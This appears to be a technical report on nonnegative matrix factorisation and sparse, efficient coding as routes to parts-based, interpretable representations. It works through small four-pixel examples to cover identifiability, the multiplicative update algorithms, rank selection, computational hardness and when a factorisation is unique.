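# Nonnegativity and sparse, efficient coding as ways to learn parts-based and interpretable representations

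## Describing data as a combination of features, and why constraints are needed

Many methods in statistics, signal processing and neuroscience describe each item in a collection as a weighted sum of patterns that the whole collection shares. A photograph of a face becomes a blend of image patterns, a document becomes a blend of topics, and the light that a satellite records from a patch of ground becomes a blend of the spectra of the materials there. An algorithm has to find both the patterns and their weights from the data alone. But a great many different sets of patterns describe the same data equally well, and most of them don't resemble anything recognizable.

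The data go into a matrix X with one column per item. If the items are images, each column lists the pixel values of one image. The model is then

X ≈ DZ.

Each column of D is a *feature*, a pattern with as many entries as an image has pixels. Each column of Z is the *code* of one image, which lists how much of each feature goes into that image. The features together form the *dictionary*, which is *overcomplete* when it holds more features than an image has pixels. The usual measure of fit is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of X and DZ. Notation varies between works (Lee and Seung, whose 1999 article on faces made one version of the model famous, write V ≈ WH), but this report uses D for the features and Z for the codes throughout.

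### The mixing ambiguity

Four pixels are enough to show the difficulty. Let an image have two pixels on top and two below, and let the first feature be a bar across the top and the second a bar across the bottom. Three images, with their features and codes, might be

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\2&0&1\\0&2&3\\0&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&2&3\end{pmatrix}=DZ.$$

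The first image shows the top bar alone, the next shows the bottom bar alone, and the last shows a faint top bar with a bright bottom one. Now take the matrix

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and put B and its inverse between the two factors:

$$DB=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\\1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^{-1}Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

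The new features are "the whole image, evenly lit" and "top minus bottom". Multiplying them by the new codes gives exactly the same X, so the data alone gives no reason to prefer the bars.

Replacing D with DB and Z with B⁻¹Z leaves the product unchanged for every invertible B, because (DB)(B⁻¹Z) = DZ. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) conclude in *Convex Efficient Coding* that the problem is worth posing only with more structure, which either forbids some factorisations or penalises some more than others. Each constraint shrinks the set of possible matrices B.

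Almost any constraint still allows two kinds of B: those that reorder the features and those that rescale them, for example by doubling a feature and halving its amounts. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats both as unavoidable and, in most applications, harmless. But rescaling needs care when a method penalizes large codes, because the algorithm can reduce the penalty just by scaling the features up and the codes down. The standard remedy is to cap the length of every feature.

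In the four-pixel example, requiring D and Z to be nonnegative rules out every B except these harmless ones. The effect of a constraint also depends on the data, and this one works only because two of the images show one bar without the other. If the top bar had been at least as bright as the bottom bar in every image, "top bar" and "whole image" would also have described the collection without negative numbers, so the constraint would have allowed both descriptions.

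### Two reference methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the features to have unit length and be at right angles to one another, but allows codes of any sign. It orders the features by how much of the variation in the data each one captures, and no other linear description with the same number of features has a smaller squared error. Vector quantisation, usually carried out with the k-means algorithm, restricts each code to a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so one feature, a *prototype*, must represent the whole image. The table compares both methods with nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in D or Z, on the three images above. It shows the PCA features as whole numbers rather than at unit length, and the calculation omits the usual subtraction of the average image.

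| Method | Two features found | Codes of the three images |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | (1, 1, 3, 3) and (3, 3, −1, −1) | (0.2, 0.6), (0.6, −0.2), (1, 0) |
| Vector quantisation | (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) |
| NMF | (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 3) |

PCA reproduces the images exactly, and its features here are unique apart from their signs, but neither feature is a bar. To leave the top of the second image dark, PCA adds 0.6 of one feature and subtracts 0.2 of the other, and the two contributions cancel there. A convention can therefore make an answer unique even when it is not the one that generated the data. Vector quantisation gives the second and third images the same code, so it loses the difference between them.

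The features learned from real images can also reflect the method or the data preparation more than what the images show. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, ran PCA and K-means on 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from natural photographs. PCA produced sine waves of various frequencies. It did the same with patches of a hand-drawn tiger, because it produces such waves from nearly any collection in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them. K-means with 256 prototypes gave mostly blurry, slowly varying patterns. After whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels, K-means gave small oriented stripes and some localised checkerboards. Mairal and colleagues suspect that the whitening created the checkerboards.

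In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write k-means, PCA, NMF and the sparse autoencoder (a newer neural-network method) as the same problem of minimising the squared error of the reconstruction DZ, with a different constraint for each method. In this formulation, choosing a method mostly means choosing a constraint.

### Two reasons to add a constraint

Chemists and earth scientists adopted nonnegativity because a sample cannot contain a negative amount of a compound, and grass cannot cover a negative fraction of a patch of ground. By the mid-1990s, as Fu and colleagues recount, researchers in both fields were factorising measured spectra under this constraint and recovering features that matched the spectra of actual materials. Lee and Seung then applied nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) to photographs of faces and obtained features resembling noses, eyes and mouths,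 which made the additive combination of parts a general idea about representation.

The other tradition started from a question about perception. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, Attneave (1954) divided a three-coloured picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells and had people guess the colour of each cell in turn, correcting them as they went. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but the six participants each made between 13 and 26. Attneave estimated that at least 97.5 per cent of the picture was redundant, meaning that a viewer could predict it from the rest, and proposed that a major function of perception is to describe the input in a more economical form.

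Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, hypothesized that neural relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. This is now called the *efficient coding* hypothesis. Under Barlow's simplifying assumptions, a relay can reduce redundancy this way only by lowering the average number of impulses it sends, so common inputs should produce fewer impulses and rare inputs more.

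Barlow's example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. Suppose (the frequencies are invented) that in 100 moments both inputs are silent 90 times, A fires alone 3 times, both fire 6 times, and B fires alone once. The inputs use 16 impulses. Barlow's rule assigns silence to the most common case, two impulses to the rarest and one to each of the others, which makes 11 impulses with no loss of information. One output fibre now fires whenever B does. The other fires when exactly one of A and B fires, which is harder to interpret than either input, so a code that uses fewer impulses is not necessarily easy to interpret.

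Barlow also speculated that only a very few cells, perhaps one, are active at any instant at the highest level of the brain. This was an early version of a *sparse code*, in which most entries are zero for any one input. Olshausen and Field (1996) later made sparseness the objective in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, and the features they learned from natural scenes resemble the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly.

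Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, conceded that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on using few neurons. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, whereas the primary visual cortex alone probably contains about a billion neurons, so the cortex does not pack the message into fewer cells. Barlow still held that redundancy matters, as a source of knowledge about the world, and argued for codes in which inputs that an animal must tell apart share few active cells. A code can be efficient in this sense and still use a very large dictionary.

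### What economy settles, and what it leaves open

Low activity does not by itself remove the mixing ambiguity, and much depends on how activity is measured. Suppose we measure it by the sum of the squared codes. Dividing the matrix B above by √2 gives a matrix that only rotates and reflects. The mixed features then have the same lengths as the bars, and the squared codes add up to 18 for both the bars and the mixture. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (Udell, Horn and colleagues, 2014) shows more generally that adding squared penalties on both factors to the PCA problem shrinks the set of solutions, but any rotation or reflection of a solution is still a solution.

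Summing absolute values instead of squares breaks the tie. The sum is 8 for the bars' codes and about 9.9 for the mixture's, so this penalty prefers the bars. Requiring nonnegative codes can also break the tie, since a rotation that preserves the sum of squares will often make some code negative. Dorrell and colleagues give this as the reason individual neurons in a nonnegative, low-energy model can carry meaning, whereas without the constraint one could rotate their responses into one another without changing the objective.

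The same questions arise inside neural networks. A *unit* in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function to produce its *activation*. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Tóth, in *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, writes it as max(0, x). ReLU units therefore have nonnegative activations, and Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, stress that many of these activations are exactly zero rather than just small. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that PCA can reconstruct negative values for a ReLU layer, which the layer can never produce.

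An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. If the decoder is linear, its weights are the dictionary D. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) states that a linear autoencoder with a squared-error cost finds the same *subspace* as PCA, that is, the same set of possible reconstructions, but that its weight vectors are generally a different basis for that subspace. This mixing ambiguity is a reason not to read meaning into the single units of a linear autoencoder. *Autoencoders* (2020) slightly overstates the match with PCA when it describes an autoencoder without nonlinear functions as reaching the same representation.

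### Four properties that people run together

Writers on these methods often use four terms interchangeably. A representation is *nonnegative* if its codes (and in NMF its features too) contain no negative numbers. It is *sparse* if most entries of each code are zero. Anyone with the matrices can verify these two properties. A representation is *parts-based* if each feature covers a portion of the input and the features add up to the whole without cancelling. It is *interpretable* if a person can correctly say what each feature stands for, which cannot be determined from D and Z alone.

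Nonnegative, sparse codes do not guarantee a parts-based representation. Vector quantisation has nonnegative codes with only one active entry, the fewest possible for a non-empty image, yet on photographs of faces each of its features is an entire face. Features can also be easy to name without being parts. "Whole image" and "top minus bottom" in the four-pixel example are not parts, because describing an image with a bright bottom half requires subtracting the second from the first.

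Fu and colleagues connect interpretability with uniqueness. If some true set of features generated the data, and the model has only one solution apart from reordering and rescaling, then that solution must be the true one, and it will mean whatever the true features mean. Such a model is called *identifiable*. The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the data were generated by combining features as the model describes. This is roughly true of spectra, but much less clear for faces or the activations of a language model.

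### The choices, in order

To learn such a representation, one must first choose whether to factorise the raw measurements, a whitened version of them, or the activations of a network trained on them. This choice alone changed the k-means prototypes above from blurs to stripes.

The choice of sign constraints depends partly on the data. NMF cannot reproduce a matrix that contains negative numbers. For such data, one can use *semi-NMF*, which keeps the codes nonnegative but lets the features take either sign. One can also allow both signs in the codes and the features and rely on sparsity, as Olshausen and Field did.

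The modeller also has to choose how sparse to make the codes and, as part of the same decision, how many features to include in the dictionary. Allowing fewer active features per input generally raises the reconstruction error, and allowing only one turns the method into vector quantisation or something close to it.

The last step, and the easiest to skip, is checking the learned features. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that they are the right ones, because the bars and their mixture have the same error. One can check whether the data meet the conditions under which the factorisation is unique, and also rerun the algorithm from a different random start and compare the dictionaries. Fel and colleagues reran sparse autoencoders on vision models and got substantially different features from identical data.

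## Factorising nonnegative data into parts

NMF approximates the data X as the product of nonnegative features D and nonnegative codes Z. There are two common ways to measure the approximation error.

The squared error, (x − y)² summed over all measured values x and their reconstructions y, suits data that scatter around DZ with Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. The generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence instead adds up

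$$x\log\frac{x}{y}-x+y.$$

Lesens, Cohen and Uçar (2026), in *An Efficient Newton Algorithm for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, explain that minimising this sum gives the most likely factors when each entry is a count from a Poisson distribution with mean y. Word counts in documents and photon counts in images are the usual examples. The two measures differ most on small counts. Predicting 2 for a count of 1 and predicting 101 for a count of 100 both add 1 to the squared error, but the first adds about 0.31 to the divergence and the second only 0.005.

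Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, traces NMF to Paatero and Tapper's *Positive matrix factorization* (1994), which appeared five years before Lee and Seung's article on faces. Paatero and Tapper designed their method for environmental data, where some measurements are far noisier than others, so they divided each error by an estimate of that measurement's uncertainty before squaring it. The Poisson objective weights errors in a similar way without needing these estimates, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. For small errors, the divergence is close to (x − y)²/(2y).

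### Coding one image with fixed features

Suppose we already have the features and only need the code. One feature, (2, 2, 1, 1), is bright on top and dimmer below, and the other, (1, 1, 2, 2), is the reverse. The image is (1, 1, 0, 0), a bar across the top.

Ordinary least squares, which doesn't constraint signs, gives the code (0.667, −0.333). This reproduces the image exactly by subtracting enough of the second feature to cancel the light the first puts in the bottom half. The best nonnegative code is (0.4, 0), which reconstructs the image as (0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4) with a squared error of 0.4. Replacing −0.333 with zero would instead give (0.667, 0) and a squared error of 1.11, because 0.667 was the right amount only in combination with the subtraction.

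The zero in (0.4, 0) is exact, which follows from the optimality conditions. Half the squared error has the derivative DᵀDz − Dᵀx with respect to the code z of an image x. At the best nonnegative code, each entry is either positive with a derivative of zero, or zero with a nonnegative derivative. Here the derivatives are 0 and 1.2, so raising the second entry would increase the error. Lowering it would reduce the error but make the entry negative, which isn't allowed.

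Gillis uses these conditions to explain why NMF tends to produce zeros even when sparsity isn't explicitly required. The conditions also apply to the entries of D. They don't produce zeros in every code, however. The image (1, 1, 1, 1) has the code (0.333, 0.333) with or without the nonnegativity constraint. In this setting, the constraint creates zeros only for images whose unconstrained code would have a negative entry.

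### Multiplicative updates

Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000), gave a simple rule for finding such codes. For the squared error it is

$$z_k\leftarrow z_k\,\frac{(D^\top x)_k}{(D^\top Dz)_k}.$$

The numerator is the overlap of feature k with the image, and the denominator is its overlap with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of the feature, the ratio is above 1 and the amount grows. If we start from the code (1, 1), the reconstruction is (3, 3, 3, 3), which is much too bright. The features' overlaps with the image are 4 and 2, and their overlaps with the reconstruction are both 18, so the new code is (4/18, 2/18) = (0.222, 0.111). The next update gives (0.286, 0.077), and after ten updates the code is (0.398, 0.002).

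The rule can't make an entry negative, because it multiplies a nonnegative number by a ratio of nonnegative numbers. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, derives it from gradient descent, which adds η[(Dᵀx)ₖ − (DᵀDz)ₖ] to each entry zₖ, where η is the step size. Only the second term could make the entry negative. Choosing η = zₖ/(DᵀDz)ₖ makes that term cancel the old value of zₖ, leaving the multiplicative rule.

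For the Kullback–Leibler divergence the rule becomes

$$z_k\leftarrow z_k\,\frac{\sum_i D_{ik}\,x_i/y_i}{\sum_i D_{ik}},$$

where y = Dz. The factor is a weighted average of the ratios between measured and predicted pixels, and the feature supplies the weights. From (1, 1) this rule happens to give the same first step, but it converges to (0.333, 0), where the reconstruction is (0.667, 0.667, 0.333, 0.333). That adds up to 2, the same total as the image, whereas the squared-error solution adds up to 2.4. Every update of a code under this rule makes the totals match. Astronomers had long used the same formula, with D fixed, to sharpen blurred images. As Lesens and colleagues note, they knew it as the Richardson–Lucy iteration.

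### Why the error never rises

Gradient descent can increase the error unless its steps are small, and these steps are large. Lee and Seung nevertheless proved that the error never increases. Their proof uses an auxiliary function G of the code, which is never below the error F and equals it at the current code. The update moves to the code that minimises G. The error there is at most the minimum of G, which is at most the value of G at the old code, and that value equals the old error.

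For the squared error, G is a quadratic bowl with the same value and slope as F at the current code but with more curvature. The curvature of F is the matrix DᵀD, which ties the entries of the code together. The curvature of G is a diagonal matrix with entries (DᵀDz)ₖ/zₖ. Because it is diagonal, we can minimise G over each entry separately, and the result is the multiplicative update. At the code (1, 1) the two matrices are

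$$D^\top D=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}18&0\\0&18\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a step of a in the first entry and b in the second, K − DᵀD contributes 8(a − b)², which can't be negative, so G lies above F. In the general proof, the difference is a sum of such squares, each multiplied by an entry of DᵀD and two entries of the code. These multipliers are all nonnegative because D and z are. The proof depends on this and would fail for features of mixed sign.

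The divergence needs a different G, which Lee and Seung build from the curvature of the logarithm. Lesens and colleagues prove that this G is as tight as possible among functions that bound the error everywhere and treat the entries separately. Their own algorithm replaces this kind of bound with a local quadratic approximation and updates the entries jointly. Each pass takes more computation, but the method is competitive with the best existing ones. They report that the multiplicative rule from 2000 was still the state of the art for this objective on many datasets.

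### Zeros that come too early

Lee and Seung's updates never increase the error, but they can settle on a factorisation that is not locally optimal. Gillis shows that Lee and Seung overstated their result when they wrote that repeating the updates is guaranteed to reach a local optimum. Because the updates multiply each entry, an entry that is zero stays zero even when increasing it would reduce the error.

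The four-pixel example shows this if we start from the code (0, 1). The first entry stays at 0 and the second goes to 0.2, which leaves a squared error of 1.6, four times the best value. The derivative for the first entry is −2.4, so increasing that entry would reduce the error, but the rule can't increase it.

Cho recommends starting with every entry positive, which avoids the problem at the outset, but rounding can later turn a very small entry into zero. In the experiments of *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011), the original updates eventually got stuck, while a version that kept every entry at or above 10⁻¹⁶ continued to improve slightly. The difference matters most for sparse data, where the best factors contain many zeros. *Near-Universal Multiplicative Updates for Nonnegative Einsum Factorization* (2026) extends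 the updates to a much wider family of factorisations and proves that every limit point is stationary, meaning it satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, though any such theorem has to exclude starts like (0, 1).

Coordinate descent avoids the difficulty. It sets one entry at a time to the best value given the others, or to zero if that value is negative. For NMF the usual version is *hierarchical alternating least squares* (HALS). The table shows both methods starting from (1, 1).

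| Pass | Multiplicative code | Squared error | Coordinate descent code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 26 | (1, 1) | 26 |
| 1 | (0.222, 0.111) | 0.79 | (0, 0.2) | 1.60 |
| 2 | (0.286, 0.077) | 0.63 | (0.24, 0.008) | 0.66 |
| 3 | (0.329, 0.050) | 0.54 | (0.394, 0) | 0.40 |
| 4 | (0.356, 0.032) | 0.48 | (0.4, 0) | 0.40 |

Coordinate descent first sets the wrong entry to zero, then corrects the mistake and reaches the exact answer. The multiplicative rule only approaches that answer, since each late pass multiplies the second entry by about 0.625. So a very small number in its output may be zero in the exact answer, and anyone who counts zeros has to choose a threshold.

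### Learning the features as well

To learn D too, the algorithm alternates. It updates the codes while holding the features fixed, then does the opposite. The rule for the features has the same form, because transposing X ≈ DZ swaps the roles of the two matrices:

$$D_{ik}\leftarrow D_{ik}\,\frac{(XZ^\top)_{ik}}{(DZZ^\top)_{ik}}.$$

Take three images: (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). PCA without centring finds a whole, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a contrast, (1, 1, −1, −1). It describes the first image as half of each and the second as half the whole minus half the contrast. NMF finds the two bars, with the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both descriptions are exact. (The bars are the only nonnegative solution here, but NMF isn't always unique; Donoho and Stodden give conditions under which it is.)

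The multiplicative rules approach the bars gradually. If the features start at (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2) and every code entry starts at 1, updating the codes and then the features once changes the first feature to (2.20, 2.20, 0.90, 0.90). After three passes it is (2.61, 2.61, 0.56, 0.56), and the values in the bottom half keep shrinking.

This second stage is harder than finding codes. With D fixed, the error is a convex function of the codes, so an algorithm can't get trapped in a local minimum worse than the best solution. The error is also convex in the features when the codes are fixed, but it isn't convex in both together. For example, swapping the two bars in the perfect solution above, along with their codes, gives a second perfect solution. If we average the two solutions, both features become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), every reconstructed image is uniformly grey, and the squared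 error rises from 0 to 2. If the problem were convex, the average of two perfect solutions would also have zero error.

The algorithm can also reach that same reconstruction on its own. If every entry of D and Z starts at 1, the two features always receive identical updates, so they stay identical. After one pass both are still (1, 1, 1, 1), the squared error is 2, and further passes change nothing. Random starting values make the two features differ from the start, so their updates can differ too.

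### Faces and encyclopedia articles

In their 1999 experiment, Lee and Seung used 2,429 hand-aligned frontal photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. They adjusted every image to the same average brightness and contrast, set the number of features to 49, and ran 500 updates of the Kullback–Leibler rule from a random start. For comparison, they ran PCA and vector quantisation on the same images with the same number of features.

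Vector quantisation gave 49 whole faces. The PCA features also spread over the entire image, and some looked like distorted faces. NMF gave local features, including several mouths and noses in different positions or shapes. A large fraction of the entries in both D and Z were zero, so each face used only some of the features and each feature covered only some of the pixels.

The choice of objective doesn't seem to explain the result, since Lee and Seung got similar features when they minimised the squared error. They also tried independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent codes, and its features covered the whole face. They attributed this to the independence assumption, because certain parts of a face tend to occur together. Gillis adds that the small number of features also matters. With 49 features for 2,429 faces, each feature has to be useful in many different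 faces. A feature that shows a whole face rarely is, because the parts that don't match another face can't be subtracted.

The hand alignment probably also contributed a good deal to learning parts. It puts the nose on roughly the same pixels in every photograph, and without it no fixed pattern of pixels could represent a nose. The evidence that the features are parts is only visual. The article shows pictures of them next to the features from PCA and vector quantisation.

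Lee and Seung then applied the method to 30,991 articles from the Grolier encyclopedia. Each column of X held one article's counts of 15,276 words, and they learned 200 features, each a list of words with weights. Many were recognisable topics. The entry on the Constitution of the United States was represented mainly by two of them, one with "supreme" and "court" and another with "president" and "congress". The word "lead" had a high weight in two features, once alongside "metal", "copper" and "steel" and once alongside "person", "rules" and "law". An additive model can separate these two senses because a word can belong to several features, and the other words in an article determine which of them the code uses.

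The article says that NMF should not be expected to find parts in every collection, and lists pictures of objects from very different viewpoints and objects with many moving joints as likely failures. It suggests that such cases would need models with several layers of hidden variables, and does not claim that nonnegativity would be enough even then. NMF also does not learn how parts fit together, for example that a face has one nose and two eyes. Even on some collections of face photographs, it returns whole-face features.

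### Choosing an algorithm and stopping it

Gillis compared four algorithms on the same kind of face data, again with 49 features, and on a large, sparse collection of documents with 20. Every algorithm ran from the same ten random starts for the same amount of time. HALS reached the lowest error on both datasets, and the multiplicative updates were slow. Solving each half of the problem exactly before switching to the other came second on the faces but did poorly on the documents. The method that needs the least computation solves an unconstrained least-squares problem and sets negative values to zero, as in the (0.667, 0) example above. Its error fluctuated without settling on the faces, and on the documents it improved quickly, then stalled at a high error.

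Software now reflects such results. The Python routine scikit-learn's *NMF* uses coordinate descent and the squared error by default, and keeps the multiplicative solver for the other objectives, including Kullback–Leibler. (It stores items as rows, so its "components" are the features, and its W holds the codes.)

Its default starting point comes from the singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA. The patterns from that decomposition can contain negative values, so they can't be used directly. In the scheme Gillis describes, the algorithm splits each pattern into a positive and a negative part and keeps the larger. For the three images above, the contrast (1, 1, −1, −1) would split into the two bars. Splitting the patterns leaves many zeros in the starting matrices, which scikit-learn fills with the average of X by default. The code reproduced in ibex's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition.nmf*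 contains a warning against using the unfilled version with multiplicative updates, which cannot change those zeros.

A run normally ends when the error has almost stopped falling, the factors have almost stopped changing, or the run reaches a limit on time or iterations. The default limit in scikit-learn is 200 iterations. Lee and Seung's run on faces mostly converged in fewer than 50.

Gillis warns that the optimality conditions, which seem a more principled test of convergence, depend on scale. Dividing D by 1,000 and multiplying Z by 1,000 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but makes the derivatives with respect to Z 1,000 times smaller, so a badly converged solution can appear to be finished. One remedy is to rescale each feature and its row of codes to equal length before testing.

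### How many features

The number of features, or *rank*, affects what the features look like more than most other settings do. Lee and Seung's guideline was that D and Z together should hold fewer numbers than X. For the face data, any rank up to 314 satisfies this guideline, so it narrows the choice very little.

According to He and Gu (2026), in *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column $\ell_{2,0}$ Regularization*, too small a rank merges or drops real components, while too large a rank adds redundant ones and makes the result more sensitive to noise and to the starting point. Both problems occur with the three four-pixel images. At rank 1, the best feature is (1, 1, 1, 1), which merges the two bars. At rank 3, the algorithm can copy the three images into D. The copy of (1, 1, 1, 1) is redundant, and the third image now has many equally good codes: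 the two bars, the copy alone, or any blend of the two. The reconstruction error is zero at both rank 2 and rank 3, so it can't be used to detect the redundancy.

The example also shows that NMF solutions at different ranks are not nested. Going from one feature to two, PCA keeps (1, 1, 1, 1) and adds the contrast, whereas NMF replaces (1, 1, 1, 1) with the bars. A name given to a feature at one rank may therefore not apply to any feature at the next.

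Most methods for choosing the rank compare the results from several values. *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* describes two common criteria. The first is a bend in the plot of error against rank. For the second, the analyst runs the algorithm many times at each rank and records how often each pair of items ends up in the same group. The cophenetic correlation summarises how consistent the groups are, and the analyst chooses the smallest rank at which it begins to fall. According to the package's documentation, 30 to 50 runs per rank are enough.

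Held-out data can also help check the choice of rank. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) tried ranks from 2 to 7 on a 92-by-39 table. For each rank, it left out one year of events at a time, learned features from the rest, and measured how well those features described the missing year. It also compared the features learned with different years left out. At rank 3, the held-out error improved substantially and the features stayed stable.

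These criteria don't always give the same rank. *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025), which concerns medical scans, found no single method that gave the best rank, and combined several into a weighted score. One of these methods hides 20 per cent of the entries of X and measures the error on them. The method of He and Gu avoids fitting each rank separately by starting with too many features and gradually raising a penalty on every feature in use, so that redundant ones drop out. They prove that this can recover the true rank, but only if the noise is small enough and the true matrix meets an extra condition on its rank.

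### Why there is no guarantee of the best solution

Even with a well-chosen rank, a run may stop at a factorisation that isn't the best one, partly because the problem itself is hard. *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (Vavasis, 2007) showed that the exact version, deciding whether a nonnegative matrix of rank k is the product of nonnegative matrices with k features, is NP-hard. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

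Vavasis first restates the problem geometrically, asking whether a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) can enclose a given set of points while staying inside a given polyhedron. In the simplest building block, the polyhedron is a square with sides of length 1, and the points are (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). Exactly two triangles work, one with the left side of the square as an edge and the other with the right side. The choice between them can stand for a true-or-false variable, and Vavasis combines many such blocks to encode a standard logic problem already known to be hard.

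Many papers cite Vavasis's result as a proof that NMF is NP-complete, including *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) in its abstract. NP-completeness would also require that a short proof exists whenever the answer is yes, and *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) points out that Vavasis explicitly left open whether it does. The 2016 paper proves that NMF is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

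Arora and colleagues showed that the exact problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of features, although Gillis considers their method too computationally demanding for real data. The exact problem is easy with two features, because any nonnegative matrix of rank 2 has an exact nonnegative factorisation. But real data are noisy, so they need the best approximation rather than an exact factorisation. Vandaele (2026) proved in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that finding this approximation under the squared error is NP-hard even for two features. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness for the same problem the month before. The problem is still easy if the best unconstrained approximation of rank 2 has no negative entries, because that approximation also yields the best NMF.

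These results concern the worst case, and ordinary algorithms often find useful factorisations. But a single run doesn't guarantee the best answer, so users usually run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the solution with the lowest error. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, a review for computational biologists, reports that 50 to 200 runs are usually enough for stable groupings of the samples. The default start in scikit-learn is not random, so rerunning it with default settings gives practically the same answer each time. Looking for other solutions requires selecting random starts explicitly.

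## Checking whether the parts found are the only ones possible

Rerunning an algorithm from many random starts helps find a factorisation with a low error, but two runs can reach the same error with different features. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden restated the problem as one about cones to determine for which data this cannot happen.

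### A cone between the data and the walls

An image with p pixels is a point in p-dimensional space, with one coordinate per pixel. No pixel is negative, so every image lies in the *positive orthant*, the region where all coordinates are zero or more. Its walls are the points where at least one pixel is zero.

The images that a set of features can produce with nonnegative codes form a cone. Its tip is the all-black image, and it has one edge along each feature. If X = DZ with Z nonnegative, this cone contains all the data. If D is also nonnegative, the cone stays inside the nonnegative orthant. An exact NMF with r features is therefore a cone with r edges that fits between the data and the orthant's boundary, and the factorisation is unique when only one such cone fits. The boundary is needed for uniqueness, because without it any cone containing the data could be enlarged and still contain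 the data.

The bars (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) exactly reproduce the two images (3, 3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 3), with codes (3, 1) and (1, 3). But the images can also serve as their own features, with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). An exact fit with two features requires each feature to be even within each half, so only the share of its light in the top half matters. The images have shares of 75 and 25 per cent. Two such features fit exactly if and only if one has a share of at least 75 per cent and the other a share of at most 25 per cent. For example, (9, 9, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 4, 4) fit the images as well as the bars do.

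If we now add the image (2, 2, 0, 0), whose share is 100 per cent, one feature has to be the top bar, because no nonnegative feature can have a share above 100 per cent. The other feature can still vary until we also add an image without the top bar, such as (0, 0, 2, 2), after which only the two bars fit.

### Do strictly positive data always leave a choice?

Donoho and Stodden argued that the same images can have many exact factorisations. Suppose that every pixel of every image is above some positive level. The single-pixel features (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on generate the entire nonnegative orthant, which contains the data. Adding a small amount δ to every pixel of each feature shrinks their cone slightly towards the diagonal, but the data lie well away from the orthant's walls, so the cone still contains them if δ is small enough. Each such δ gives a different exact factorisation.

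This argument uses as many features as pixels. The conclusion also holds for two features, as the shares of light show. It is not true in general, however. Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, constructed six images of six pixels from three features:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&1&0\\1&\alpha&0\\1&0&\alpha\\\alpha&0&1\\0&\alpha&1\\0&1&\alpha\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z=D^\top.$$

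For α = 0.3, the pixels of X = DZ range from 0.09 to 1.09. None is zero, and yet the factorisation is unique.

Three features span only a three-dimensional slice of the six-dimensional space. In a cross-section of that slice, the features' cone appears as a triangle, the data as a hexagon inside it, and the six walls as a larger hexagon outside. The triangle touches both hexagons, though they don't touch each other. Each image uses only two features, so it lies on a side of the triangle. Each feature has two dark pixels, so each corner of the triangle lies on two walls. For α = 0.5 and α = 0.7, Laurberg and colleagues found a second triangle that also fits between the hexagons.

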